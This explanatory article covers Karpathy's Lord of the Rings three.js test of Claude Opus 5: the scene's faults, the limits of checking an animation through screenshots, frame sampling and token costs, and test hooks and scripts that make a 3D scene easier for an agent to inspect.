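# How Claude Opus 5 checked its own 3D scene in Karpathy's Lord of the Rings test

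## What Karpathy asked for and what Claude Opus 5 built

On Saturday, 1 August 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an animated 3D scene of the opening of *The Lord of the Rings*, J. R. R. Tolkien's fantasy novel. Claude Opus 5, a large language model (LLM) from Anthropic, wrote the program that draws the scene. Karpathy gave the model the first paragraph of the book and a budget of about $10, and asked for a version that would run in a web browser.

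The scene runs and viewers recognised the story, but it contains mistakes that a person watching soon notices. Karpathy connected them with how the model checked its work. Claude Opus 5 could not watch the animation play, so it saved still images of the running program and looked at those. Anyone who gives a model similar visual work, or has to decide whether the result is finished, faces the same problem. It is less clear how much of the trouble the still images explain, since at least one of the mistakes is visible in a still.

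Karpathy works for Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 5, so he is not a neutral party. He has worked there since May 2026 on pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*. Before that, he co-founded OpenAI, led AI at the carmaker Tesla and later ran an education startup, Eureka Labs.

### Agents, tokens and three.js

A language model on its own reads text or images and writes text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a code editor or browser and reading the results. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the task to the model, carries out each command the model writes, adds the result to what the model reads next, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model reports that the work is done, or when the budget runs out.

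*HackerTube* (Karpathy, 2026) gives a later example. Karpathy asked Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, for a video site made up of recommendations from a programmers' forum. In about two hours, the agent downloaded the forum's comments, filtered them, used a second model to remove spam, built the site and put it on a server. Karpathy obtained an access key, started the server and bought the domain name, but he wrote no code and ran no commands. His harness was Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. The reports on the Tolkien scene do not name the harness, so it may or may not have been the same one.

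A token is the unit of text or image data that a model reads or writes, and companies charge by the token. A short English word is usually one token. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. Simon Willison, a software developer who tests new models on his weblog, lists Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent uses tokens to reason, reread its own files and view every screenshot, as well as to write the code it delivers.

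Three.js is a JavaScript library that draws 3D graphics in a web browser. A program that uses it sets up a scene of objects, lights and cameras, each with a position, and three.js draws the scene many times a second. A position is three numbers, (x, y, z). By convention, x runs to the right, y up and z towards the viewer. The objects are made of polygons, which are small flat faces that share edges and have a colour or pattern on them.

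Placing things correctly takes some geometry. Suppose a program models a hobbit's house as a turf dome, half a sphere with a radius of 5 units and its centre at (0, 0, 0). Every point on the dome's surface satisfies x² + y² + z² = 25. A door at ground level in the middle of the front belongs at (0, 0, 5). A window 3 units to the right and 1 unit up belongs at z = √(25 − 9 − 1), or about 3.9. If the code gives the window the same depth as the door, z = 5, the window hangs more than a unit in front of the turf. Three.js draws it there without an error or warning. Karpathy's scene has windows that float clear of the house, though the cause may be different.

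The program makes things move by recalculating their positions before each redraw, typically sixty times a second. To send a butterfly round a flower at (2, 0, 6), the code might set x = 2 + cos(t), z = 6 + sin(t) and y = 1 + 0.2 sin(8t), where t is the time in seconds. The butterfly then circles the flower about once every six seconds and bobs a little more than once a second. To tell a story, the code also has to control when each character appears and where the camera points.

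Kobsik (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI* that most 3D developers take ready-made objects from libraries, load surface textures as image files and leave the physics to a game engine. In the demonstrations people made with Claude Opus 5 that week, code computed the shapes and textures, and a single HTML file could hold the whole thing. The model has to supply what the prompt leaves out, such as how wind moves through a field of grass. Kobsik contrasts this with Google's Genie 3 and with video models, which compute a sequence of images and produce nothing a person could edit. A three.js scene is a program that anyone can open and change.

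### The run

According to press reports, Karpathy supplied the paragraph and a budget of 1 million tokens, about $10, and asked for a three.js rendering of the story. The reports do not include the full prompt, so it is unknown whether he added anything about style, length or checking.

The model then worked for about two hours and wrote about 5,500 lines of code. At roughly ten tokens per line, the code would account for only 55,000 tokens of the million-token budget. Most of the tokens the model used probably went to work such as reasoning, rewriting and looking at images. This is only an estimate, and the reports do not include the run's total token use.

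Claude Opus 5 placed and animated the objects by itself. The audio came from ElevenLabs, which sells computer-generated speech and sound. Karpathy put the source code online with the scene so others could play it back and modify it, The Decoder reports.

Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026) quotes the post in which Karpathy called the result "kind of janky but fun" (janky means clumsy and unreliable). He was impressed that a language model could arrange so many polygon objects by their coordinates alone and also program their movements. He argued that nobody would spend the time to build something so specific by hand, but a model makes it almost free. He imagined game worlds made on demand, with the user as the hero or a side character. Some viewers answered that $10 is not free, and that nobody would pay it for this scene once the novelty had gone.

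$10 was a small budget by the standards of that week. Kobsik describes a Minecraft clone that took 25 million tokens. 新智元's *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (2026), a Chinese report on the same wave of demonstrations, gives 690 million tokens and $423 for one 3D game, and 1.2 billion tokens and $863 for a bicycle racing game. A model on a small budget may leave errors that it would otherwise have found and fixed, but it is unknown whether that happened here.

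Karpathy ended his post with the weakness that the run had exposed. In worlds and games, he wrote, language models "can't easily audit their work" because they are not able to "efficiently and natively perceive videos or play games". He claimed only that a model's ways of checking an animation are awkward, not that it has none, which is more careful than some of the retellings. The Decoder wrote more bluntly that the model could not watch its own video output and had to rely on screenshots, and that errors followed.

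The rest of the passage comes from two reports in other languages. According to InternetUA's *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026), a Ukrainian article, Karpathy said that the model took many screenshots, made several mistakes and left the result quite rough. He named multimodality (handling images, video and sound as well as text) and playing games as abilities that models still lack. The article is reliable only for the general meaning of his words, because it translates them into Ukrainian and misinterprets "three.js" as a request for three JavaScript versions of the text.

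The two translations also describe the mistakes differently. In InternetUA's version, they explain why the finished scene is rough, while in 新智元's, the model botches things several times along the way. This matters because a mistake that the model noticed in a screenshot partway through would show that the screenshots helped, and only mistakes left in the finished scene would count as failures of that check. Karpathy's remark, as the two outlets translate it, doesn't distinguish between mistakes the model caught and mistakes it missed.

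The model took "many" screenshots, but the exact number is unknown. It would help to know whether it took most of them early, while building the house, or late, once the characters were moving, and whether it chose new camera angles or kept photographing the opening view.

### The faults that viewers described

Most viewers who disliked the scene complained in general terms about crude modelling. The specific faults they named are few:

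| Fault | Does a single still show it? |
|---|---|
| Windows float in the air, clear of the house | Yes, from most angles |
| Small cubes flutter about that might be bees or butterflies | In part: the cubes are visible, the fluttering is not |
| Bilbo, the main character, vanishes by magic and later reappears the same way | No: in any one image he is simply present or absent |

Karpathy's explanation, the inability to watch video, cannot be the whole reason the gaps between the windows and the walls survived. Such a gap does not depend on movement, and a screenshot from the side would show it. A screenshot from straight in front may not, because a flat picture does not record depth.

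Opinions differ on the cubes. In a still they are small coloured blocks near the ground, and only their fluttering suggests insects. One viewer named them as a favourite part of the scene. Whether they are a fault depends on how much realism one expects from a scene made of simple polygons.

Bilbo's vanishing is a different kind of fault, because the model very likely wrote it on purpose. Tolkien's opening recalls that Bilbo once disappeared from his home country, the Shire, and came back unexpectedly. He had gone on a journey, but the scene shows him fading out on the spot, as if by a spell. One viewer took this as proof that the model had misunderstood the text. Another argued that the passage is drily humorous, that the neighbours in it are baffled by Bilbo, and that a model with a single paragraph to work from could reasonably play the line as a visual joke. Judging the effect requires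 motion, or at least several images in order. But if the vanishing was deliberate, a full video would have confirmed that the code worked as intended, and the model would have had no reason to change it.

### Why he wanted something harder than a pelican

Informal drawing tests for language models go back at least to 2023, when Microsoft researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing figures in technical documents. In a paper known as *Sparks of AGI*, they cited the drawing as evidence of spatial reasoning. The Decoder notes that GPT-4 had been trained only on text at the time, which made a recognisable unicorn more surprising than it would be today.

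Willison's version asks for a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format made of written instructions for drawing lines and shapes. He chose an absurd subject because such a drawing was unlikely to be in a model's training data. The test costs very little to run, and anyone can see at a glance whether the bird is on the bicycle. Early results were often just scattered shapes, and for a while a decent pelican was a fair sign of an unusually capable model.

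Karpathy opens his post by remarking that "we're starting to leave the territory" of such prompts. Some viewers disagreed, saying that the pelicans still have faults and that a hired illustrator would do much better. Willison's later pelicans do have flawed details. His best one from Claude Fable 5.2 has a good frame and its legs on the right side of the bicycle, but it also has odd little fingers on the handlebars and a pouch that does not quite meet the beak. A pelican he got from Claude Sonnet 5.5 wears a misshapen helmet.

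Other viewers replied that the test was meant to tell models apart, not to produce a perfect pelican, and that it does this poorly now that every leading model draws a passable bird and the remaining differences are a matter of taste. That seems right, even if the pelicans are still flawed. Willison has since asked the free version of Claude for a web page with a 3D pelican on a bicycle, drawn with WebGL, the browser technology that three.js builds on. He called the result a solid effort.

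A story in three dimensions requires more, because the objects have to look right from more than one side, the movements have to make sense, and the events have to follow the text. Several viewers welcomed the poor quality of the Tolkien scene because they thought a new test should start with bad results to leave room for measuring improvement.

### Objections to the Tolkien scene as a test

Many viewers thought Karpathy had picked the wrong book. The pelican test relies on an unfamiliar subject, but few novels have inspired more pictures than *The Lord of the Rings*, and the training data very probably includes decades of illustrations and a famous series of films. The model evidently drew on the wider story, because Bilbo's house looks like the one in the films and a ring appears at the end, although the opening paragraph neither describes the house nor mentions a ring.

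One viewer replied that Tolkien's earlier book, *The Hobbit*, already gives Bilbo a home inside a hill with a round door and round windows, so the resemblance need not come from the films. Others argued that a model that has seen a thousand pictures of the house still has to turn it into coordinates, polygons and timed movements, none of which a film contains. The objection therefore weakens the scene most as evidence of imagination, much less as a test of construction, and hardly at all as a test of whether the model can check its work, since knowing what the house should look like ought to make a floating window easier to spot.

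Testing with a less famous text would settle part of the argument. One viewer gave Claude Opus 5 roughly the first page and a half of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. The model declined to use the text word for word, on copyright grounds, but produced a scene the viewer found interesting. Others suggested using an extract from a book not yet published.

Some people also suspected that Anthropic had trained its models on three.js in particular, because so many early demonstrations of its models used the library. If so, the scene would be weak evidence of general spatial ability. Users with experience of other tools disagreed. They reported good results from Claude with Blender, a professional 3D program, and with shapes built directly in Python. They thought so many demonstrations used three.js because a browser page is the easiest thing to share.

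The same prompt can also produce a better or worse scene the next time, and one viewer compared judging a model by a single result to judging dice by a single throw. Karpathy published one scene and did not present it as a ranking of models, so the criticism applies mainly to people who treat it as one. But having only one scene limits what anyone can infer about the errors, because floating windows in one run may be a recurring fault or an accident. Repeating the test is also expensive and slow. Willison's pelican from Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost 5.74 cents and took 41 seconds, while one Tolkien scene costs about 175 times as much and takes about 175 times as long.

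Viewers who wanted to try the test on other models complained that they could not find the prompt. Someone replied that another user had tried the idea and got a result at least as good, so the exact wording was probably nothing special. That is reassuring about the demonstration, but comparing models still requires giving each one the same instructions.

The test also has no score. Kobsik says prompts that ask for a game or a scene have no standard tasks, no rating scale and no control over how many attempts each model gets. He still considers them useful as a rough first gauge, because anyone can repeat them and judge the result on screen without knowing how to program. The Decoder calls them vibe checks. Pelican drawings are easier to judge this way than animations, because two drawings fit side by side, while two animated scenes take minutes to watch and may go wrong at different moments.

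Some people rejected the exercise because, they said, worlds and games of this kind look good in a short clip but are dull to use. That was hard to dispute in August. By late October, Willison (2026) had changed his mind about what models could do, as he explains in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*. He writes that earlier models made things that looked like games, but that the hard part was making one that was fun to play. With Claude Opus 5.5 he made four that he enjoyed, without looking at the code. His report reflects one person's taste and concerns a later model, but it suggests that such games need not stay dull.

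A last complaint was that demonstrations like this one test the model and the harness together. The harness gives the model its tools, and a model with a better way of photographing its scene might have produced a better one. A fair ranking of models would have to use the same harness for each. The harness also matters for explaining why the windows float, because it determines which images the model can see.

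## What screenshots show of a moving scene and what they leave out

A screenshot is a flat picture of a scene at one moment and from one angle, so it leaves out what the program could draw at other moments or from other angles. The reports on the Tolkien scene do not describe how Claude Opus 5 took its screenshots.

### From the code to the picture

The code contains everything about the scene, but the scene is hard to picture from it. A reader can work out where the butterfly will be at a given second from its formula, but it is much harder to tell from 5,500 lines of code whether a tree hides the front door.

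The harness opens the page in a headless browser, which a script controls without a visible window. The program runs as it would for a viewer, with time passing, sound playing, and keys and clicks working. It also tracks values that never appear on the screen, such as a character's walking speed or the next event in the story.

The script then saves an image. A full-HD screenshot has 1920 × 1080 pixels, about two million, and each pixel records one colour. The image has no sound, so the agent cannot tell whether the narration fits the action. It also doesn't show whether a click would work or what the program's internal values are. If Bilbo is not in the picture, the agent cannot tell from it whether he is indoors, behind a tree, outside the frame or completely transparent, or whether the code failed to create him.

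A screenshot loses depth when three.js turns the scene into a flat image. For each pixel, three.js keeps the nearest solid surface in that direction and leaves out whatever is behind it. A point x units to one side of the camera's line of sight and s units in front of the camera appears f × x/s pixels from the centre of the image, where f is a constant that depends on the camera's field of view. A point twice as far to the side and twice as far in front appears in the same spot.

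The floating window on the turf dome described earlier is an example. It belongs at about (3, 1, 3.9), but the faulty code puts it at (3, 1, 5). Suppose the camera is 20 units in front of the centre of the house, level with the window, and has a 50-degree field of view. In a full-HD image, f is then about 1,158 pixels. The misplaced window appears 1,158 × 3/15, or 232 pixels, to the right of the centre, compared with about 215 pixels if it were in the right place. The error moves the window by only about 16 pixels and makes it slightly larger, so it still looks correct in the image.

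With the camera at the side of the house, also 20 units from the centre, the same window appears as a thin sliver about 48 pixels outside the dome's outline, with background showing between them. The position of Claude Opus 5's camera is unknown, so the floating windows in Karpathy's scene may have been impossible to spot in its screenshots or easy to see.

Finally, the model reads the image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which counts as one token, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. A full-HD screenshot needs 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, or 2,691 tokens. Claude Opus 5 reads an image of that size as it is but shrinks larger ones. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude keeps the proportions and picks the largest size at which neither side exceeds 2,576 pixels and the whole image takes no more than 4,784 tokens. A 4K screenshot, 3840 ×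 2160 pixels, therefore shrinks to 2576 × 1449. It has four times as many pixels as a full-HD one, but the model gets only about a third more detail in each direction. Moving the camera closer is a better way to inspect something small than taking a larger screenshot.

Anthropic also warns that Claude locates things in an image only approximately, may miscount large numbers of small objects, and can misread very small images. A cube-shaped bee ten pixels wide covers about an eighth of one patch, and the window's 16-pixel shift is just over half the width of a patch. The model may still notice either one, but relying on it to do so is risky.

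Recording the animation as a GIF does not help, because Claude accepts the file but uses only the first frame. An agent could therefore judge a ten-second clip by its first frame alone.

### How many stills it takes

Frame sampling means representing a moving scene by a limited number of stills taken at chosen times. Suppose a fault is visible for d seconds and the agent takes a still every D seconds. If d is less than D, the next still shows the fault only if it begins in the last d seconds of the gap between stills. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any point in that gap, the chance of catching it is d/D. If d is at least D, the chance is 1.

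Suppose an agent checks a 60-second scene by taking 20 stills, one every three seconds, and a character's arm passes through his body for half a second. The chance that a still catches this is 0.5/3, or about 17%, so the agent will usually see no sign of the fault. To be sure of catching it, the agent would need a still every half second, or 120 stills.

The formula holds when the stills are evenly spaced and the fault happens once, at a time unrelated to the schedule. Stills taken at random times are less likely to catch the fault, because some fall close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. With n random stills over T seconds, the chance of catching it is roughly 1 − (1 − d/T)ⁿ, which in this example is about 15% for 20 stills and 63% for 120.

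Most agents check the scene after each round of changes, but this helps less if the script always takes its pictures at the same times. An agent that looks at seconds 0, 3, 6 and so on sees the same 20 moments of the minute in every round, and can keep missing the arm passing through the body between them. If the agent starts half a second later each round, six rounds cover the whole minute at half-second intervals.

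Checking from more camera positions multiplies the number of stills the agent needs. If the arm is visible from only one of four positions and the agent does not know which, it needs 120 stills from each, or 480 in total. If it splits its original 20 stills among the four positions, its chance of catching the fault drops to about 4%.

Some events also need more than one frame. If Bilbo takes one second to fade out, stills taken three seconds apart have a one-in-three chance of catching him partly transparent. Otherwise he is there in one still and gone in the next, as if he had walked behind a hill, and the agent has to guess what happened or go back to the code.

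The floating windows are present throughout the scene. As long as they stay in view, a handful of stills is enough to capture them, so the timing of the screenshots cannot have hidden them. Either the camera angles hid the gap, or a screenshot showed it and the model didn't notice, or the model noticed and didn't fix it.

### When a walking figure looks frozen

Screenshots can also hide a repeated movement when the time between them is a whole number of cycles. If a hobbit's walk cycle, one step with each leg, lasts exactly one second and the agent takes one still a second, his legs are in the same position in every picture. His body moves along the path, so he seems to glide over the ground. Stills three seconds apart give the same result, because he completes exactly three cycles between them.

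A figure that walks correctly and one whose legs are stuck produce identical pictures here, so the agent may try to fix a walk that was fine or accept one that is broken.

How the legs appear to move depends on the fraction of a cycle left over between one still and the next. If the hobbit's walk cycle lasts one second, stills taken every 0.9 seconds catch the legs nine tenths of a cycle further on each time. This looks the same as going back by one tenth, so the hobbit seems to be walking slowly backwards while moving forwards. At half-second intervals, the legs switch between two positions, which shows that they move but not in which direction. The agent needs more than two stills per cycle to follow a regular movement, and several more to judge whether the feet land properly.

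The butterfly circles the flower every six seconds and bobs quickly, but in stills taken every three seconds it would seem to hop from one side of the flower to the other, and to rise and sink about once every 17 seconds. The fluttering cubes in Karpathy's scene are hard to judge from widely spaced pictures for the same reason.

A burst of stills solves this for one movement at a time. With eight pictures in one second, the agent can see the whole stride. But if it can take only 20 pictures in total, the remaining 12 are five seconds apart, and the chance of catching a half-second fault elsewhere falls from 17% to 10%. Spacing the pictures unevenly requires fewer of them, but shows only that the legs move, not how well.

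### What the stills cost

The obvious answer is to take more pictures, but Karpathy's budget of 1 million tokens limits how many. The table estimates how much of that budget the pictures alone would use. It combines Anthropic's token rule with the input price for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists as $5 per million tokens. A picture at the smaller size, 640 × 360 pixels, needs 23 × 13 patches, or 299 tokens.

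| Stills | At 1920 × 1080 (estimate) | At 640 × 360 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53,820 tokens, $0.27 | 5,980 tokens, $0.03 |
| 120 | 322,920 tokens, $1.61 | 35,880 tokens, $0.18 |
| 480 | 1,291,680 tokens, $6.46 | 143,520 tokens, $0.72 |

Twenty full-size stills use about 5% of the budget, and 120 use about a third. Capturing stills from four cameras every half second exceeds the budget at full size but uses about 14% of it at the smaller size.

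These figures count each picture once, but the user normally pays for it more than once, because the harness resends the whole conversation, including earlier screenshots, with every request. Anthropic lowers the price of this repetition by caching, which means storing the processed material for a short time. On Claude Opus 5, storing costs $6.25 per million tokens and each later reading costs $0.50 per million. For 120 full-size stills, that is about $2.02 at first and $0.16 at every further step. After 50 more steps, the pictures would have cost about $10, which was Karpathy's entire budget. A harness can avoid most of this cost by removing old screenshots from the conversation. It is unknown whether Karpathy's harness did so, or whether his million tokens included material that the model read more than once.

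Output on Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million tokens, so a 100-token comment on a picture adds a quarter of a cent. That is more than it costs to read a small still once, but much less than it costs to read a full-size one.

Small stills are cheap enough to send in numbers that come close to video. Ten pictures per second of a one-minute scene make 600, the most that Anthropic accepts in one request for models with a large context window (the amount a model can read at once). *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on the launch of Claude Opus 5, gives its context window as 1 million tokens, so the model qualifies. The 600 stills come to 179,400 tokens, or about $0.90 to read once. A $10 budget therefore left room for at least one close look at the movement, if the harness could take the pictures. But stills this small lose detail, shrinking the ten-pixel bee to about three pixels and the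 16-pixel error in the position of the window to about five.

### Which models accept video

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude models accept still images but not video, unlike Google's Gemini models. This restriction applies to all the models in Anthropic's image guide, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that runs on Claude therefore has to convert any recording into stills before Claude can view it.

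OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as input for that model, but not audio or video. Later versions of GPT-6 could differ. OpenAI's *Models*, an overview from when GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's flagship, lists text and images as the input for all its latest models at the time. Switching from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore not have given Karpathy a model that could take video of the scene as input. Meta's Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and Muse Spark 1.3 also take only text and images, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

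Every Gemini model can process video, according to Google's developer guide. That includes Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released in October and describes as its most capable model. But Gemini also sees only some of a recording's images. By default, it extracts one frame per second, adds a timestamp for each second and processes the sound. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate, which developers can change.

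The formula for stills therefore applies to video too. A browser that redraws a scene 60 times a second produces 3,600 images in a minute, and Gemini at its default setting receives 60 of them. A fault that lasts half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in one of those frames. The hobbit with the one-second stride looks frozen again, because each frame shows him at the same point in his stride. At two frames per second, the model is sure to receive a frame that shows the fault, but the hobbit's legs appear in only two positions.

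Gemini uses 66 tokens for each frame at low resolution or 258 at high resolution, plus 32 tokens per second for sound. A minute of video at the default frame rate therefore uses roughly 6,000 or 18,000 tokens. At ten frames per second and low resolution, it would use about 42,000. That is still practical, so someone who sends Gemini a recording of an animation should raise the frame rate before trusting the answer. Tokens from different companies are not equal units, so these counts are not evidence that Gemini is cheaper than Claude for the same job.

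On 1 September 2026, a month after Karpathy published his scene, Google added a mode in which the model selects which parts of a video to process. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, describe how the model searches the recording, loads selected frames or sound, and re-examines interesting stretches at a higher frame rate. They list several uses, including detecting split-second changes that are easy to miss at one frame per second. The mode was at first available on three smaller models. In November, Google Cloud also listed it for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon.

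This is close to what a careful person does with a suspicious clip. It works best when the question or the first pass gives the model a reason to look at a particular moment. If the arm passes through the body between two sampled frames, and the frames on either side look normal, the model has no reason to look there. A prompt that asks about each character's arms would help, but writing it requires guessing where the fault is. Google recommends its ordinary fixed-rate mode for frame-by-frame inspection.

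Karpathy's complaint about video is accurate for Claude but less clearly so for Gemini. Gemini accepted video before September and can also process the narration, though it works from sampled frames. A harness could have let Claude write the scene and then sent a recording of it to a Gemini model for feedback.

Even so, the recording would have answered only some of the questions that a still leaves open. With enough frames, it would have shown how the cubes flutter, how Bilbo disappears and whether the voice matches the action. But the camera follows a single path, and if that path never passes the side of the house, a window placed in front of the wall could look correct in all 3,600 frames. The recording also wouldn't have shown objects that stay hidden behind others, or the program's internal values.

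### Why watching is not playing

Karpathy's complaint had a second half, about playing games, and better video input would not remove that limit.

A recording shows only one course of events. Suppose the Tolkien scene were a game and the player could walk straight through the fence around Bilbo's garden. The fault would appear only in a recording where the player walks into the fence, whatever the frame rate. The number of possible courses also grows quickly with the number of choices. A game with ten yes-or-no choices in a row has 1,024 courses, each of which needs its own recording.

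To playtest a game, which means checking it by playing as a user would, an agent also has to act on what it sees before the scene changes. If a model takes three seconds to look at a screenshot and choose a key, a game that redraws 60 times a second will have drawn 180 more images before the key is pressed. A player who was standing at the edge of a pond in the screenshot may be in the water by then.

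The delay would have mattered little in the scene Karpathy published, because people mainly watch it, but it would matter a great deal in the worlds he imagined, where the user is the hero.

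## Making a 3D scene easy for an agent to inspect

An agent that writes a three.js scene controls the scene's clock, cameras and printed values. It can therefore add test hooks, which are functions that let a test set the program's state. A script can use these hooks to pause the scene at any second and capture an image from any angle. The reports on Karpathy's run mention only screenshots, so we don't know whether Claude Opus 5 added test hooks.

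### Running the page and reading the error log

The agent starts by opening the page in a headless browser. Playwright, a free library for controlling browsers from a script, does this in a few lines of JavaScript. A headless browser draws the same scene as a visible one and also works on a server without a screen.

Such a server often has no graphics chip, so it draws slowly. OpenAI's *Building games with Astra* (2026) describes Void Explorer, a three.js space game that a developer built with the company's Astra model. In a headless browser that did all its drawing in software, the game averaged 251 milliseconds between frames, and 199 after the player's ship got a new 3D model. The browser was therefore drawing four or five frames a second, where a good home computer might draw 60. Such a browser can produce accurate stills, but it is poorly suited to judging whether movement looks smooth.

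Next the agent reads the browser's error log, before it looks at any screenshots. A misspelt function name appears in the log as a line of text, whereas a screenshot shows only that a character is missing. The log also uses far fewer tokens than an image. Under OpenAI's *develop-web-game skill*, a file of instructions for its coding agent Codex, the agent should fix the first new error before it continues, which makes sense because one error often causes several others. The picture can still be wrong when the log is empty, since a window in mid-air causes no error.

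### Fixing the random seed and the clock

Many scenes scatter grass, trees or insects at random, so a tree that hides the door in one run may stand elsewhere in the next. The agent then cannot tell whether its last change moved the tree. The agent can avoid this by using a fixed seed, the number from which a random number generator starts, because the same seed always gives the same sequence. JavaScript's built-in `Math.random` does not let a program choose the seed, so the agent has to replace it with a generator that does.

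Emscripten (2014), a tool that turns C and C++ programs into code for the web, includes a short file that produces the same "random" numbers on every run. It starts from 0, adds 1.8912, cubes the sum and keeps the part after the decimal point, then repeats the calculation from that result. The first two numbers are always 0.764 and 0.722. If all the objects in a scene share one sequence, adding a flower that uses up a number moves everything placed after it. Giving the trees, flowers and insects a sequence each keeps a new flower from moving the trees or insects.

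A fixed seed can also hide faults that appear only with other seeds. Scott Sun's *threejs-visual-validation skill*, a set of agent instructions for three.js graphics, specifies at least three seeds when a program generates plants or trees. The agent can use one seed while making repairs, then try the others before finishing.

The clock also needs to be controlled. Normally the program reads the computer's time before each redraw, so a screenshot meant for second 12 may show 12.1 in one run and 12.3 in the next. There are two ways to control the clock, and the choice depends on the scene.

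For an animated story, the program can compute every position directly from a given time. The instructions for HyperFrames, a tool for rendering web animations frame by frame, require the agent to write a function that draws the scene at a given time, and they forbid reading the computer's clock. The agent can then jump to second 41, or back to second 3, without running the animation in between. The butterfly described earlier already works this way, because its position is a formula in t.

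A game is different, because the player's position depends on what happened before. Here the program has to advance in set steps:

```js
function advance(seconds) {
  const steps = Math.round(seconds * 60);
  for (let k = 0; k < steps; k++) updateScene(1 / 60);
  renderer.render(scene, camera);
}
```

Calling `advance(0.25)` advances the game by 15 steps of a sixtieth of a second, then draws one picture. OpenAI recommends a hook like this, named `window.advanceTime`, and warns that automated tests can be unreliable without it. The program's normal loop must stop during the test, or game time will also pass between pictures.

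Fixed time steps matter most in a slow browser. Suppose a character runs at 6 units a second towards a fence 0.2 units thick. At 60 frames a second, he moves 0.1 units per frame, and a simple collision check will find him inside the fence. At four frames a second, he moves 1.5 units per frame and can land on the far side without touching it. The agent would then try to fix a fault that most players never encounter. But a test that always uses small steps will miss faults that appear on slow computers, so one run with larger steps is also useful.

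### Fixed cameras and one sheet of stills

The agent should capture the scene from named cameras whose positions are written into the code. If it adjusts the camera each time until the view looks about right, it cannot compare one round with the next. Sun asks for near, normal and far views. For Bilbo's house, the viewer's camera, a side camera and an overhead camera would be more useful, because the side camera shows whether the windows touch the wall.

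An overhead view may require hiding the roof. *Architectural visualization with Astra* (Ricouard, 2026) shows a house that Astra modelled in Blender, including a view without the roof, surrounding forest or surface textures, in which the rooms and openings are easy to follow. Glow, blur and fog can also conceal faults, so Sun wants each effect to have an off switch. To find out why patches of ground disappeared, the developer of Void Explorer used tests that compared the pixels with and without the mask that hides overlapping terrain.

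The stills then go onto one sheet in chronological order, each labeled with its time. Dominik Peters's *manim-skill* (2026), written for a Python library that draws mathematical animations, uses a four-by-four grid. The agent looks at the whole sheet, then opens at least one still at full size. If something happens too fast to follow, the agent samples more frames per second.

Sixteen stills of 640 × 360 pixels take 4,784 tokens whether the agent views them separately or as one 2560 × 1440 sheet, which Claude Opus 5 can read without shrinking. The sheet helps because the agent sees the order of events at once. For example, a character who faces left in one still and right in the next is easier to notice when the two pictures are side by side.

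Three sheets, one per camera, total 14,352 tokens, or about 7 cents at Claude Opus 5's input price. Ten rounds would take about 14% of Karpathy's budget if the harness removes old sheets from the conversation. The stills are so small that the gap between the misplaced window and the dome in the side view is only 16 pixels, compared with 48 in full HD, so it is worth rendering one full-size picture from that camera.

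A program can also compare consecutive stills before the agent looks at them. OpenMontage's *Character Animation QA*, another set of agent instructions, includes this check to confirm that something moves. The check catches an animation that never started, but it cannot distinguish a good walk from a bad one.

### Printing the state as text

A state readout prints positions, speeds and other values as text. It answers a question that a still leaves open when Bilbo is missing from the picture:

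```json
{ "t": 41, "bilbo": { "exists": true, "position": [1.2, 0, 7.5],
  "opacity": 0, "inFrame": true, "blockedBy": null } }
```

Bilbo is in the scene, within the camera's view, and nothing is in front of him, but his opacity is 0, so he is completely transparent. If he were behind a tree, the tree's name would appear in `blockedBy`. The readout doesn't show whether he is supposed to be transparent at second 41.

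OpenAI asks for a function, `window.render_game_to_text`, that returns enough information to play the game without seeing it. This includes the player's position and speed, obstacles, timers, the score and a note on which way the axes run. OpenAI prefers to list only what is visible, to keep the text short. Omissions matter more in a story scene, so the list should also include every character who is supposed to be there, whether or not they are visible.

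The values in the readout have to come from the objects that three.js draws. A variable called `walking` may be true while the legs never move, because the code that sets the variable is separate from the code that moves the legs. Sun similarly writes that a debugging control that changes a label but not the picture is worse than none, because it creates false confidence. When the readout and the screenshot differ on whether something is on the screen, OpenAI's instructions are to trust the screenshot.

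Void Explorer's test hook, for example, reports in text the flight mode, the active camera and whether the terrain has finished loading. According to OpenAI, the game's tests can detect when a ship jumps between positions during a transition, or when ground is visible but not yet solid. A single screenshot may not show either problem.

This script joins the steps so far. It assumes that the scene has a hook called `sceneTest`, which draws a given second from a given camera and returns the readout:

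```js
const browser = await chromium.launch();
const page = await browser.newPage({ viewport: { width: 640, height: 360 } });
page.on("pageerror", e => console.log("ERROR", e.message));
page.on("console", m => { if (m.type() === "error") console.log("ERROR", m.text()); });
await page.goto("http://localhost:8000/?seed=7&test=1");
await page.waitForFunction(() => window.sceneTest?.ready);
for (let i = 0; i < 16; i++) {
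  for (const cam of ["story", "side", "above"]) {
    await page.evaluate(([t, c]) => sceneTest.show(t, c), [i * 3.75, cam]);
    await page.screenshot({ path: `${cam}-${i}.png` });
  }
  console.log(await page.evaluate(() => sceneTest.state()));
}
await browser.close();
```

### Repeating the check after each change

The agent runs the same script after every meaningful change. Checking only at the end would use fewer tokens, but the agent would have to work out which of many changes caused a fault. In OpenAI's skill, the best documented set of instructions for this loop, the agent makes one small change, sends the game a short burst of key presses and mouse clicks, pauses, and inspects the new screenshots and text. It resets the game between tests so a score or a damaged enemy left over from one does not affect the next. It also keeps a progress file that begins with the user's original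 request.

The skill explicitly requires the agent to open and look at the screenshots, not merely save them. If a picture seems wrong because of the headless browser itself, the agent repeats the test in a visible window.

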